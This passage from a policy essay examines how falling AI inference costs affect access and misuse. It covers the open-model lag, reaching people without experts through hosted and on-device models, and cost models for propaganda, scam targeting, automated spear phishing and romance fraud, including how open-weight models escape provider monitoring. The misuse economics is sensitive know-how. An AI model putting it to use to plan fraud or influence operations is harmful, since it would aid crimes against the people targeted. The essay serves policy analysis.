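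The four-month estimate covers models of any size, including many that need a server. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better on an index of many tests. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag is six months.

If the two studies' estimates are even roughly right, the need for expensive hardware delays home users by months, not years, and people who can rent a server hardly wait at all once the weights are out. The studies used different tests and definitions, so subtracting the lag for models of any size from the lag for models that run on a gaming card would be a poor measure of the delay that compression research could remove.

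A common objection is that developers of small and open models tune them to public tests, so the real gap is wider. Epoch AI raises this objection about its own figures and reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 42 percent of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78 percent. Tuning isn't the only possible explanation, because the private test may be harder or may suit GPT-5.5 better.

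How far behind a model appears depends on the test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4 Pro scored below a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even then. Short tests may therefore understate the gap on long attacks, though AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

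AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its tests showed open models catching up in cybersecurity. It warned that this might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026. That July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another leading Chinese model significantly below the most recent frontier models. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months also gives no sign of further narrowing, although it comes from a different set of tests.

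The evidence supports a lag of roughly four to eight months for people with access to a server, and six to eight months seems more likely for difficult work. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

### What defenders can do with the time

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread a "critical period". They want leading developers to test for such capabilities and warn governments early, so that governments and companies can build defences before most attackers have the same tools. AISI draws a similar conclusion from its measurements, and describes the lag as time for people who protect computer systems to prepare.

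The idea is practical for software flaws, because a defender with a frontier model can search for flaws and fix them before a weaker model can exploit them. But a fix only protects people who install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Six months' warning is useful if organisations update their systems in that time, but much less useful for equipment that nobody updates for years.

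It is less clear that a better model helps defend against other kinds of harm. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. They suggest controlling physical inputs instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Sexual deepfakes are harder still to counter with a better model, because a company's more powerful image generator doesn't help the person in the picture. Time to prepare may still help, but only if schools, police forces and websites use it.

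Where defence looks hopeless, Heim and Pilz favour gaining time, for instance by limiting irresponsible groups' access to computing power. Pilz and colleagues also ask frontier developers to give weights only to responsible researchers, and they mention bans on some areas of research as a possible last resort. They do not ask people who work on efficiency to stop. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power will be enough once modest budgets buy strong models. They also point out that the "governance window", the period in which only a few organisations have powerful AI, lets those organisations accumulate power. Prolonging it to prevent misuse would give them more time to do so.

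### Whether cheaper use means more use

A lower price might also lead each person to use a model more, like the fraudsters in the previous section who went from 100 messages each to 500. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it overall.

Epoch AI warns against assuming that better efficiency always increases total consumption. Most studies of modern energy markets find that it reduces consumption, although in water markets it has often had the opposite effect. Epoch AI still argues that spending on AI is likely to rise, because each improvement in efficiency makes larger training runs more worthwhile and lets AI take over more kinds of work. Spending on computation for AI had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms became much more efficient.

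Misuse can increase even if total spending falls. Suppose the quantity people buy varies with price as

quantity ∝ price^(−e),

where e is the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls tenfold and e is 0.5, people buy about 3.2 times as much and spend 68 percent less. If e is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and spend 3.2 times as much. Only the second case is a Jevons paradox, but a spammer sends more messages in both. The quantity stays the same only if e is zero.

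The elasticity probably differs a lot between kinds of misuse. Epoch AI's essay gives mobile phones as an example of saturation, since people who own one have little use for a second. Someone who wants fake images of one particular person may soon have as many as they want, while a fraudster can keep adding targets until the money from replies no longer covers the costs. At low enough prices, the fraudster can also profit from methods that used to lose money, such as holding a long conversation with every target.

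Overall demand for AI is still far from saturated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This demand comes from all kinds of users, so its growth doesn't show whether misuse is growing at the same rate. A shortage also raises the price of hosted models, as may have happened at DeepSeek that August. Higher prices would restrain misusers along with everyone else, except people who already run a model on their own hardware.

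## The view that cheaper models bring help to people who now go without

The World Bank and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) focus mainly on the people whom falling costs could help. Billions of people have no doctor, farm adviser or private tutor to ask. A modest model can supply some of what those experts know, and lower running costs let more households and public bodies with smaller budgets afford it. The World Bank calls such tools "small AI", which its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* defines as affordable applications that run on everyday devices such as phones. When the World Bank (2026) launched its next big report on the subject, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries could benefit without large models or big data centres.

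### Who goes without

About 2.2 billion people are offline, and low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (2025), a report for UNESCO by Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, puts the number offline at 2.6 billion, but it uses a 2024 estimate.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives a larger figure, 3.4 billion, for people who don't use mobile internet. Around 3.1 billion of them have mobile broadband coverage but stay offline for other reasons, such as cost, and the other 300 million have no coverage. Women are more likely than men to go without. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women and 595 million men don't use mobile internet, according to *810 million women still not using mobile internet* by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

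Getting people online would close only part of the gap in AI use. The World Bank reports that 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27 percent in low-income countries, a 3.4-fold difference. But in April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, a roughly 36-fold difference. These figures leave out other chatbots, including those reached through WhatsApp, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it still seems too big for connection problems alone to explain.

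### Why a modest model can be worth a lot

The gain from a model is the difference between how well someone does with it and how well they would have done without it. Suppose a specialist correctly diagnoses 95 percent of diseased crops, a model correctly diagnoses 80 percent, and a farmer's guesses are right 50 percent of the time. A farmer who can call the specialist has no use for the model, but a farmer who can't call one would gain 30 percentage points by using it. Improving the model to 90 percent would add another 10 points, a third of what that farmer gained from having a model at all.

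Real cases can look like this. Nuru, a phone application that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, was more accurate than the agricultural officers whose job is to advise farmers. In Sierra Leone, primary schools have 42 pupils per teacher, and only 19 percent of the teachers in one survey had a bachelor's degree. A chatbot that explains a topic adequately could be valuable there, even if it would add little in a school with specialist staff and a library. (A later section covers what trials have found.)

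People with nobody to consult also have nobody to check a model's answers, which weakens this argument. A confident wrong diagnosis can leave someone worse off than a guess would, because they act on it. And the benefits may go to people who already have some advantages. A WhatsApp assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only those already doing well, apparently because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

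### Two ways to reach a model

The World Bank's definition of small AI is broader than the name suggests. It includes large models in distant data centres, provided that people can use them from a basic phone. The *World Development Report* describes five tools:

| Tool | What it does | Where the model runs | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photo | On the phone | Offline |
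| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from a cough | On the phone | Offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili | On the organisation's own server | Text message |
| Rori | Teaches mathematics | In the cloud (large model) | Text message |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions | In the cloud (large model) | Voice call |

The two tools that run on the phone classify photos or sounds and don't generate language. The three that answer questions or teach all depend on a server, and two of them use a large model in a data centre. So Gill's remark is right if it means that poorer countries needn't build large models themselves, but they still need access to large models built by others.

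Efficiency research has made language models easier to run on one's own device and cheaper to use through a hosted service. According to the World Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the original ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Over the same two years, the price of a million tokens of output of that quality fell from around $20 to a few cents.

### What a hosted answer costs

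The best evidence on the economics comes from Sierra Leone, where 469 teachers and head teachers sent a chatbot 40,350 questions on WhatsApp over 17 months. The chatbot passed their questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran on OpenAI's computers. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software that imitated a cheap phone to search Google's Sierra Leonean site for a sample of the questions, and measured the data that each result used.

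The average web page needed 2,499 KB and the average chatbot answer 0.80 KB. At the local price of $1.01 per gigabyte, loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41. For the chatbot, the researchers added the charge for inference:

cost per answer = data price × size of answer + input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens.

The data for a thousand answers costs less than a tenth of a cent, so nearly all of the cost is inference, and the total fell quickly as inference got cheaper. A thousand answers would have cost $30.70 in 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024. The last figure uses the price of GPT-4o mini, a newer model than the one that answered most of the teachers' questions. The chatbot was far more expensive than the web in 2022, level with it in 2023, and an eighth of the price in 2024. If each question is sent with a long chat history, the 2024 figure rises to $0.63, which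 is still well below the cost of the web pages.

Web pages cost more to load than the chatbot's answers mainly because they contain images, advertisements and code. The average result had 3,311 words of text, or roughly 20 KB. Loading a thousand such pages as plain text would cost about 2 cents, much less than the chatbot's answers. But most of the web isn't plain text, and a teacher would still have to find the answer in all those words on a small screen, while the average chatbot answer had only 156 words.

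The saving for each teacher was also small. The average user asked 8.4 questions a month. If a teacher would otherwise have opened three web pages per question, the data would have cost about 6 cents a month. That is worth something in a country where average income was around $500 a year, but it probably isn't why teachers chose the chatbot. When Björkegren and colleagues asked them why they chose it over search, 85 percent said it gave a useful answer right away, and 65 percent said it worked better with their internet connection.

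Falling prices matter much more to whoever pays for the service. If 100,000 teachers each asked 8.4 questions a month, the answers would have cost about $310,000 a year at the 2022 price and $3,000 at the 2024 price. The first sum would be a serious expense for a charity, while even a small education ministry could easily afford the second. This seems to me the strongest evidence for the access argument, because the cheaper service reaches the same people with the same phones.

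It also suggests that further price cuts would do little for a service like this one. Halving a $3,000 bill would save $1,500, but every teacher in the study would still need one to several hours of training. The share of teachers using the chatbot fell from 70 percent in the first month to about 25 percent in the seventeenth, even though it was free for them throughout. Cheaper inference could still make a real difference for voice, images and long reasoning, which take more computation.

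The chatbot's answers were good enough to be useful. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers online from around the world and showed them answers and web pages without telling them which was which. The teachers found inaccuracies in 10 percent of the chatbot's answers and 31 percent of the web pages. But they saw only one page per question, and people who search the web normally compare several.

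### What a model on the phone adds

A model that runs on a phone works without a signal. When clinics tried a Google tool that screens photos for diabetic eye disease, slow connections made uploads take more than a minute, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours. A model running on the clinic's own device would have avoided both problems. It wouldn't have helped with the poor lighting that led the tool to reject more than a fifth of the nurses' photos.

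Running the model locally also keeps questions about a pregnancy or an infection away from a foreign company, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. An organisation can get much of the same protection by running an open-weight model on its own server, as PROMPTS does, and its users then need only a basic phone. But the server is worth the money only if it answers many questions. If it costs $1,000 a month, that would buy over 3 million hosted answers at the Sierra Leone price.

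For people who do want a model on a small device, Verdadero and colleagues offer encouraging results. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, with much smaller models that other developers had trained for a single task. The small models used between 15 and 37 times less energy and scored higher on all three tasks:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, score (%) | Small models, score (%) |
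|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| Translating | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Answering questions | 90.0 | 92.7 |

The small translation models take up about 0.3 GB each, so almost any smartphone could store one. But each translates in only one direction between two languages, and they did worse on data unlike their training data. That is a serious drawback for a nurse using a tool built in another country. The researchers also ran their tests on a gaming graphics card, not a phone.

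### The phones people own

A general chatbot needs more memory than a translation model. The 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Verdadero and colleagues tested take up 5.6 to 5.9 GB, so they need a phone with at least 8 GB. Cheap phones have much less. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a Tecno Spark 8C, which came with 2 to 4 GB and is from a brand common in sub-Saharan Africa. If the operating system and other apps need 2 GB, the 4 GB version has room for a model with about 3 billion parameters at 4.5 bits per weight. The 3.8-billion-parameter model that matched the original ChatGPT would be slightly too large. Small models have improved since 2024, so a 3-billion-parameter model may now do as well, but the 2 GB version of the phone could hardly run a chatbot.

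Many people don't have even a cheap smartphone. In 2024, 24 percent of Africa's population owned a smartphone, compared with 56 percent worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Kizhakedath's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People* reports that the median entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries cost $54 that year, or just under 16 percent of monthly income.

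Phones have since become more expensive, partly because AI data centres and phone makers buy memory from the same chip industry. ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026) reports that the GSMA blames the higher prices on demand from AI. By June 2026, some entry-level phones cost over 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to CCS Insight's *Global Smartphone Market to Decline 15% in 2026 amid Memory Chip Crisis* (2026). Mzekandaba's *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (2026) reports that memory and storage chips made up more than 64 percent of the component cost of phones under $99.

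So the AI boom puts on-device models at a disadvantage. It funds the data centres that serve hosted models, and it raises the price of memory, the component a phone most needs to run its own model. Compression offsets some of this by reducing the memory a model needs. Second-hand phones may also help, because an old expensive phone often has more memory than a new cheap one.

The mobile industry is trying to make phones cheaper. The GSMA estimates that up to 1.6 billion people who can't afford a smartphone at current prices could afford one at $30, according to Tech-ish (2025). GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* describes plans to pilot $40 phones in six countries, and warns that memory prices are making such low prices harder to reach. A phone at that price would probably have too little memory to run a general chatbot, but it could run WhatsApp, which was all the teachers in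 Sierra Leone needed.

### Electricity, language and reading

In low-income countries, less than half the population has access to electricity. Generating text on a phone uses little power. At the 5 watts and 12 tokens a second from the first section, a 200-token answer takes 17 seconds and about 0.02 watt-hours, so a hundred answers would use around an eighth of a typical phone battery. A slower phone would use more. The main difficulty for a household without electricity is keeping a smartphone charged at all, and a basic phone lasts much longer between charges.

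Language is a harder problem, and cheaper inference does little to solve it. Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, because those languages have so little digital text for training. The Sierra Leone results come from teachers who work in English. Developers can adapt an open-weight model to a neglected language, as the makers of PROMPTS did with a Swahili version of Meta's Llama. The World Bank doubts that the market will pay for enough of this work, and wants governments to open up their data and help developers get computing power.

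Many people also can't read well enough to use a text chatbot. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice calls get around this, but they add the cost of airtime, which cheaper models don't reduce. Speaking a 156-word answer takes about a minute. If airtime costs 2 cents a minute, a thousand spoken answers cost $20 in airtime, compared with 30 cents for generating the text.

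### Whom each route can reach

| Situation | Hosted model | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB and a good connection | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap smartphone, slow or costly data | Yes, by text chat | Single-task or very small models |
| Basic phone with a signal | Yes, by text message or voice call | No |
| Smartphone without a signal | No | Yes, if it has enough memory |
| No phone | Through someone else's phone | Through someone else's phone |

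Hosted models could reach far more of the people who now go without than on-device models could. About 3.1 billion people who don't use mobile internet live within range of a signal, and many of them could use a text or voice service on a basic phone. On-device models are the only option for people beyond the network, but there are at most 300 million of them, and few are likely to own a phone with several gigabytes to spare. On-device models also serve people whose connection is unreliable and people who don't want a company to see their questions, though sharing a phone limits that privacy. In Sierra Leone, 40 percent of surveyed teachers had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot.

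Sharing can also make better hardware affordable. Many families cannot afford a $200 phone, but if a health worker carries one on visits to 200 households, it costs $1 per household. The worker can use it where there is no signal, translate for people who cannot read, and question an answer that looks wrong. The poorest and most remote people are more likely to get access to an on-device model this way than on a phone of their own.

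## Is the cost of running a model what holds misusers back?

Cheaper inference can increase misuse only if inference is a noticeable part of the cost of misuse. If a propagandist spends 95 percent of their budget on staff and 5 percent on a model, making the model free saves only 5 percent. If the model is the only expense, a tenfold price cut lets the same budget buy ten times as much output. How much a price cut helps a misuser therefore depends on their other costs, which vary a lot.

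### What a propaganda post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compares two ways of producing short social media posts. Employees can write them by hand, or a language model can write drafts while an employee reads each one and then approves, lightly edits or rejects it. The costs per usable post are

by hand: w/L

with a model and a reviewer: (w/(αL) + IC)/p

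Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. A person can prompt for and review drafts α times as fast as they can write posts, so they get through αL drafts an hour. IC is the inference cost of one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p accounts for the rejected drafts, which cost as much to generate and review as the usable ones.

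Propaganda agencies don't publish their accounts, so Musser pieced together ranges from other sources:

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | $1.41–9.53 an hour | $5.47 | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| L | 5–25 posts an hour | 15 | Press reports on the same operations |
| α | 2–10 | 6 | Studies of programmers who use coding assistants |
| IC | $0.0006–0.024 a draft | About $0.01 | Providers' fees in 2023, with an allowance for running a model on one's own hardware |

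At the midpoints, a handwritten post costs 36 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a post from the model costs

($5.47/90 + $0.01)/0.75 ≈ 9.4 cents.

If inference becomes ten times cheaper, IC falls to $0.001 and the post costs 8.2 cents. This saves the propagandist about 13 percent, compared with the 74 percent saved by adopting the model. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage.

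Musser also drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the model became worth using once 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent. At 75 percent usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saved about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. When he varied one quantity at a time, none of his estimates depended heavily on inference cost. The break-even point depended almost entirely on α, which is uncertain because reviewing code may be a poor guide to reviewing propaganda.

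An earlier report that Musser co-wrote leaves inference out of the comparison altogether. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, argue that the cost of running an existing model can be negligible beside the cost of labour. The model then pays for itself whenever

reviewing speed ÷ writing speed > 1/p.

If one draft in five is usable, the reviewer has to read at least five drafts in the time it takes to write one post to break even. Musser's fuller formula gives almost the same break-even share, 19 percent at his midpoints. With free inference, it would be 17 percent.

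Inference cost matters more where labour is cheaper. Musser's high wage figures come mostly from older operations, whose staff wrote five or six posts an hour. A Russian operation in 2022 offered only $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, so a handwritten comment cost it between 6 and 14 cents. At the midpoints of the pay and output ranges, with α and p as before, reducing inference cost from 1 cent to 0.1 cents lowers the cost of a machine-written comment from 3.4 to 2.2 cents, or 35 percent.

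### The same sum at 2026 prices

Musser assumed that a post takes 40 tokens. The most expensive model he priced was GPT-4, at $60 per million tokens. OpenAI now charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and Willison (2026) reports a price of $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With Musser's other midpoints and 75 percent usable drafts, the costs are:

| Model | Inference per draft | Usable post, with reviewer | Usable post, no reviewer |
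|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.24 cents | 8.4 cents | 0.32 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.16 cents | 8.3 cents | 0.21 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.002 cents | 8.1 cents | 0.003 cents |

Inference costs 120 times less with Luna than with GPT-4, but the reviewed post costs only 4 percent less. Even if inference were free, the post would cost 8.1 cents.

The table leaves out prompts and reasoning tokens, which can add significantly to the cost of a flagship model. If each draft needs a 300-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, inference costs 4.4 cents per draft with GPT-6.2 Astra and about a twentieth of a cent with Luna. Even if every Astra draft were usable, a reviewed post would cost 10.5 cents, compared with 8.2 cents for Luna with 75 percent of its drafts usable. Luna would be cheaper as long as at least 59 percent of its drafts were usable. A propagandist who wants short posts therefore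 has little reason to pay for a frontier model, and suitable models are already so cheap that further price cuts hardly matter.

### When nobody checks the posts

If no one reviews the posts, there is no wage to pay, and a tenfold fall in inference cost cuts the cost of each post by 90 percent. The unusable posts are published too, which may not bother someone who only wants to flood a discussion. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) identifies 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to post without review. Some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, which a reviewer would probably have noticed.

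Automation also makes some kinds of propaganda affordable for the first time. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a website could show readers articles written for their demographic group. A thousand versions of a 1,000-token article cost 50 cents in output tokens with Luna and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Paying an editor $5.47 an hour to check each version for three minutes would cost $274.

But once the text is nearly free, other costs make up most of the total. The accounts that Yang and Menczer studied had posted about 150 times each. If a fake account costs $1 to set up and lasts for 150 posts, it adds about two-thirds of a cent to each post, more than 300 times the price of writing the post with Luna. A further tenfold fall in the price of text would therefore cut the total cost per post by less than 1 percent. Musser thinks that in human campaigns, too, maintaining a network of accounts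 may cost far more than writing the posts. Networks also become harder to hide from platforms as they grow. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that OpenAI similarly found that the impact of campaigns depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination.

Propagandists may not try to minimise costs. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology became available, and he suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than technical progress does. A government department whose status depends on how many people it employs might prefer to keep using human writers.

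### What monitoring can add to the bill

The provider of a hosted model can raise a propagandist's costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Musser assumes that each closure costs the propagandist between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If the only alternative is writing by hand, and 75 percent of the hosted model's drafts are usable, the provider has to detect about 4 percent of outputs (95 percent interval 0.9 to 12 percent) to make the propagandist give up the model. Depending on how good the model is, ideal monitoring could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of 10 million posts.

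An open-weight model changes this, even if it is slightly worse, because nobody can close the user's account. The propagandist stays with the hosted model only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂,

where P is the cost of each closure, λ is the chance that the provider detects a given output, and p₁ and p₂ are the usable shares for the hosted and open models. The right-hand side is the cost of the extra drafts that the worse model requires. If the open model is 90 percent as good, the propagandist switches once the provider detects roughly 0.2 percent of outputs. Monitoring can then add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

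Musser also gives a much larger maximum, $740,000, for a case where 70 percent of an open model's drafts are usable and 75 percent of a hosted model's are. That figure is hard to reconcile with his formula, which gives about $67,000 at the midpoints.

Inference cost also matters little in this calculation. Efficiency research matters more because it lets a propagandist run a good enough open model on modest hardware. Training a model from scratch is rarely worthwhile. In Musser's example, a propagandist can adapt an existing open model for $600, so spending $4.6 million on a better one pays off only after about 410 million posts.

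### Why fraudsters choose their victims

A propagandist can post to a crowd, but many frauds require a separate conversation with each victim. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that fraudsters keep telling a story most people recognise as a scam because it puts off sceptical people, who would take up the fraudster's time and then refuse to pay. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, he notes, but every reply leads to hours of correspondence.

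Suppose a share d of the population would eventually pay, each of them brings a net gain of G, and each failed attempt costs C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C).

With a gain of $1,000 and a cost of $20 per failure, at least 2 percent of people have to be potential victims for an attacker to break even. If a chatbot cuts the cost of a failure to 20 cents, one person in 5,000 is enough.

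Above that cost, the fraudster does better by pursuing only the most promising people. In one of Herley's examples, 1 percent of people would pay, the gain is nine times the cost of a failure, and the fraudster has a fairly good way of ranking targets. The most profitable plan is to pursue 34 percent of the people who would pay and 1.3 percent of everyone else. If C falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the same curve gives about 80 percent of the people who would pay and 17 percent of everyone else. In a city of a million people, the number of victims rises from 3,400 to about 8,000, and the number drawn into a fraudulent conversation rises from about 16,000 to 175,000.

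Cheaper conversations also help fraudsters who start with little money. Herley describes one with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries. That fraudster has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 per attempt, the chance is under 1 percent. Some volunteers answer scam emails to waste the sender's time, which works well against a person but would work less well against a chatbot, which uses only a few tokens to reply.

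These results come from a model of a rational fraudster, and Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and suggests that beginners may copy a low-effort format that has worked before. Whatever explains the Nigerian emails, anyone who has to spend hours on each target has a reason to be selective, and automation weakens that reason.

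### What phishing experiments show

Phishing emails try to get people to click on a malicious link or reveal a password. Personalised ones take longer to write, because the attacker has to research the target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searches the web for information about a person and writes a suitable email. They tested it on 101 volunteers, who had agreed to receive marketing emails but didn't know that the study was about phishing:

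| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human checks | 56% |

The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand, including 23 minutes of research. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage the study uses, that labour costs $3.10. The tool did the same work for about 4 cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports an even lower cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, but that covers only the writing, since the models received the personal details as input.

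The human checks added little for their cost. They took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, which costs about 24 cents at the Russian wage. With about 25 people in each group, the two-point gain in clicks could easily be due to chance. Even if the gain were real, it would bring in only about 7 cents per email under the study's central assumptions. This suggests that reviewers, who account for most of the cost in Musser's model, may disappear from some operations as models improve.

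To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assume that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one. Each automated email then brings in an average of $1.72. It costs 14 cents, of which 4 cents is for the model, 1 cent for sending, and 9 cents for a minute of the attacker's time. Cutting the cost of inference tenfold would lower the total to 10.5 cents, saving a quarter of the cost but only 2 percent of the expected revenue.

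The cost of building the tool matters much more than the cost of running the model. The researchers estimate that development costs $16,120, which an attacker would recover after targeting 10,213 people. Free inference would reduce that number to about 9,960, while halving the development cost would reduce it to about 5,100. AI that helps criminals write software may therefore help phishers more than cheaper tokens do.

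The profit figures are rough. The conversion rate comes from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. The researchers also count 30 minutes of labour for every email from the human experts, although the experts wrote one message for all 25 people in their group. A human can therefore attack a small group of similar people much more cheaply than the figures imply. Automation has the advantage when the group is large and varied, because one message won't suit everybody.

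Price cuts may matter more to defenders than to attackers. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97 percent of 363 phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones, though the test included only 18 legitimate emails. An attacker pays for a model only when sending an email, but an email company that checks every message also pays to read the harmless ones. At 500 tokens per message, reading a billion messages a day would cost $4 million daily at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens and $50,000 at Luna's price of 10 cents. Only the second sum looks realistic for a free email service.

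### Long conversations and forced labour

In romance-baiting scams, workers spend weeks or months befriending victims online, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, using trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found targets and built trust, mostly through scripted chat that a language model could handle.

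All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate or polish messages or draft replies. None described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through a provider's API (the interface that lets software use a hosted model).

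Long conversations use many tokens because the model has to reread earlier messages, or a summary of them, before each reply. Suppose a conversation lasts two months with 50 replies a day, and that for each reply the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 50. At full token prices, the conversation costs $78 with the flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and about $1 with the small model, Luna. If a worker costs the syndicate $600 a month and keeps 30 conversations going, each conversation costs $20 a month, or $40 over the two months. The worker is cheaper than the flagship model but far more expensive than the small one. Whether cost is still a barrier in late 2026 therefore depends on whether a small model can keep a victim's trust for that long.

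The evidence on trust comes from larger models of an earlier generation. Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded 46 percent of the time and the human partner 18 percent. The difference amounts to about six people, the apps were different, and the human partners had only six hours of training. A professional scammer might have done much better, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over savings.

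If the insiders are right about cost, expensive inference has led syndicates to use people instead of models, but it hasn't prevented the fraud. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so $78 per conversation would be affordable if even one target in a hundred paid. Cheaper models could increase the number of victims, as Herley's formula predicts. Workers now drop people who have little money, reply rarely or seem suspicious, but a chatbot costing $1 per conversation could keep talking to them. It could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers, which would be a benefit.

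OpenAI's reports also show models assisting human scammers more often than replacing them. In one case study of a romance scam, the operators seemed to use the model mainly to translate chats. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the criminals and propagandists OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a partial exception, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

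The next large case was not fully automated either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, quotes OpenAI's account of long romantic conversations under false identities and of forged passports and legal notices. According to Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, the AI helped the operators work faster and reach more people but did not carry out the scams automatically. But OpenAI can only report misuse that it detects among its own users, so a syndicate that had automated its conversations with an open-weight model would not appear in these reports.

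### Video and AI agents

Generating video takes far more computation than generating a short post, so inference is a larger part of the cost. Suppose a hosted model costs 10 cents per second of video. A 30-second clip then costs $3, and five minutes of a reviewer's time at Musser's midpoint wage costs 46 cents. A tenfold cut in the model's price lowers the total by 78 percent, from $3.46 to 76 cents. Making a different clip for each of 10,000 voters would then cost $7,600 instead of $34,600.

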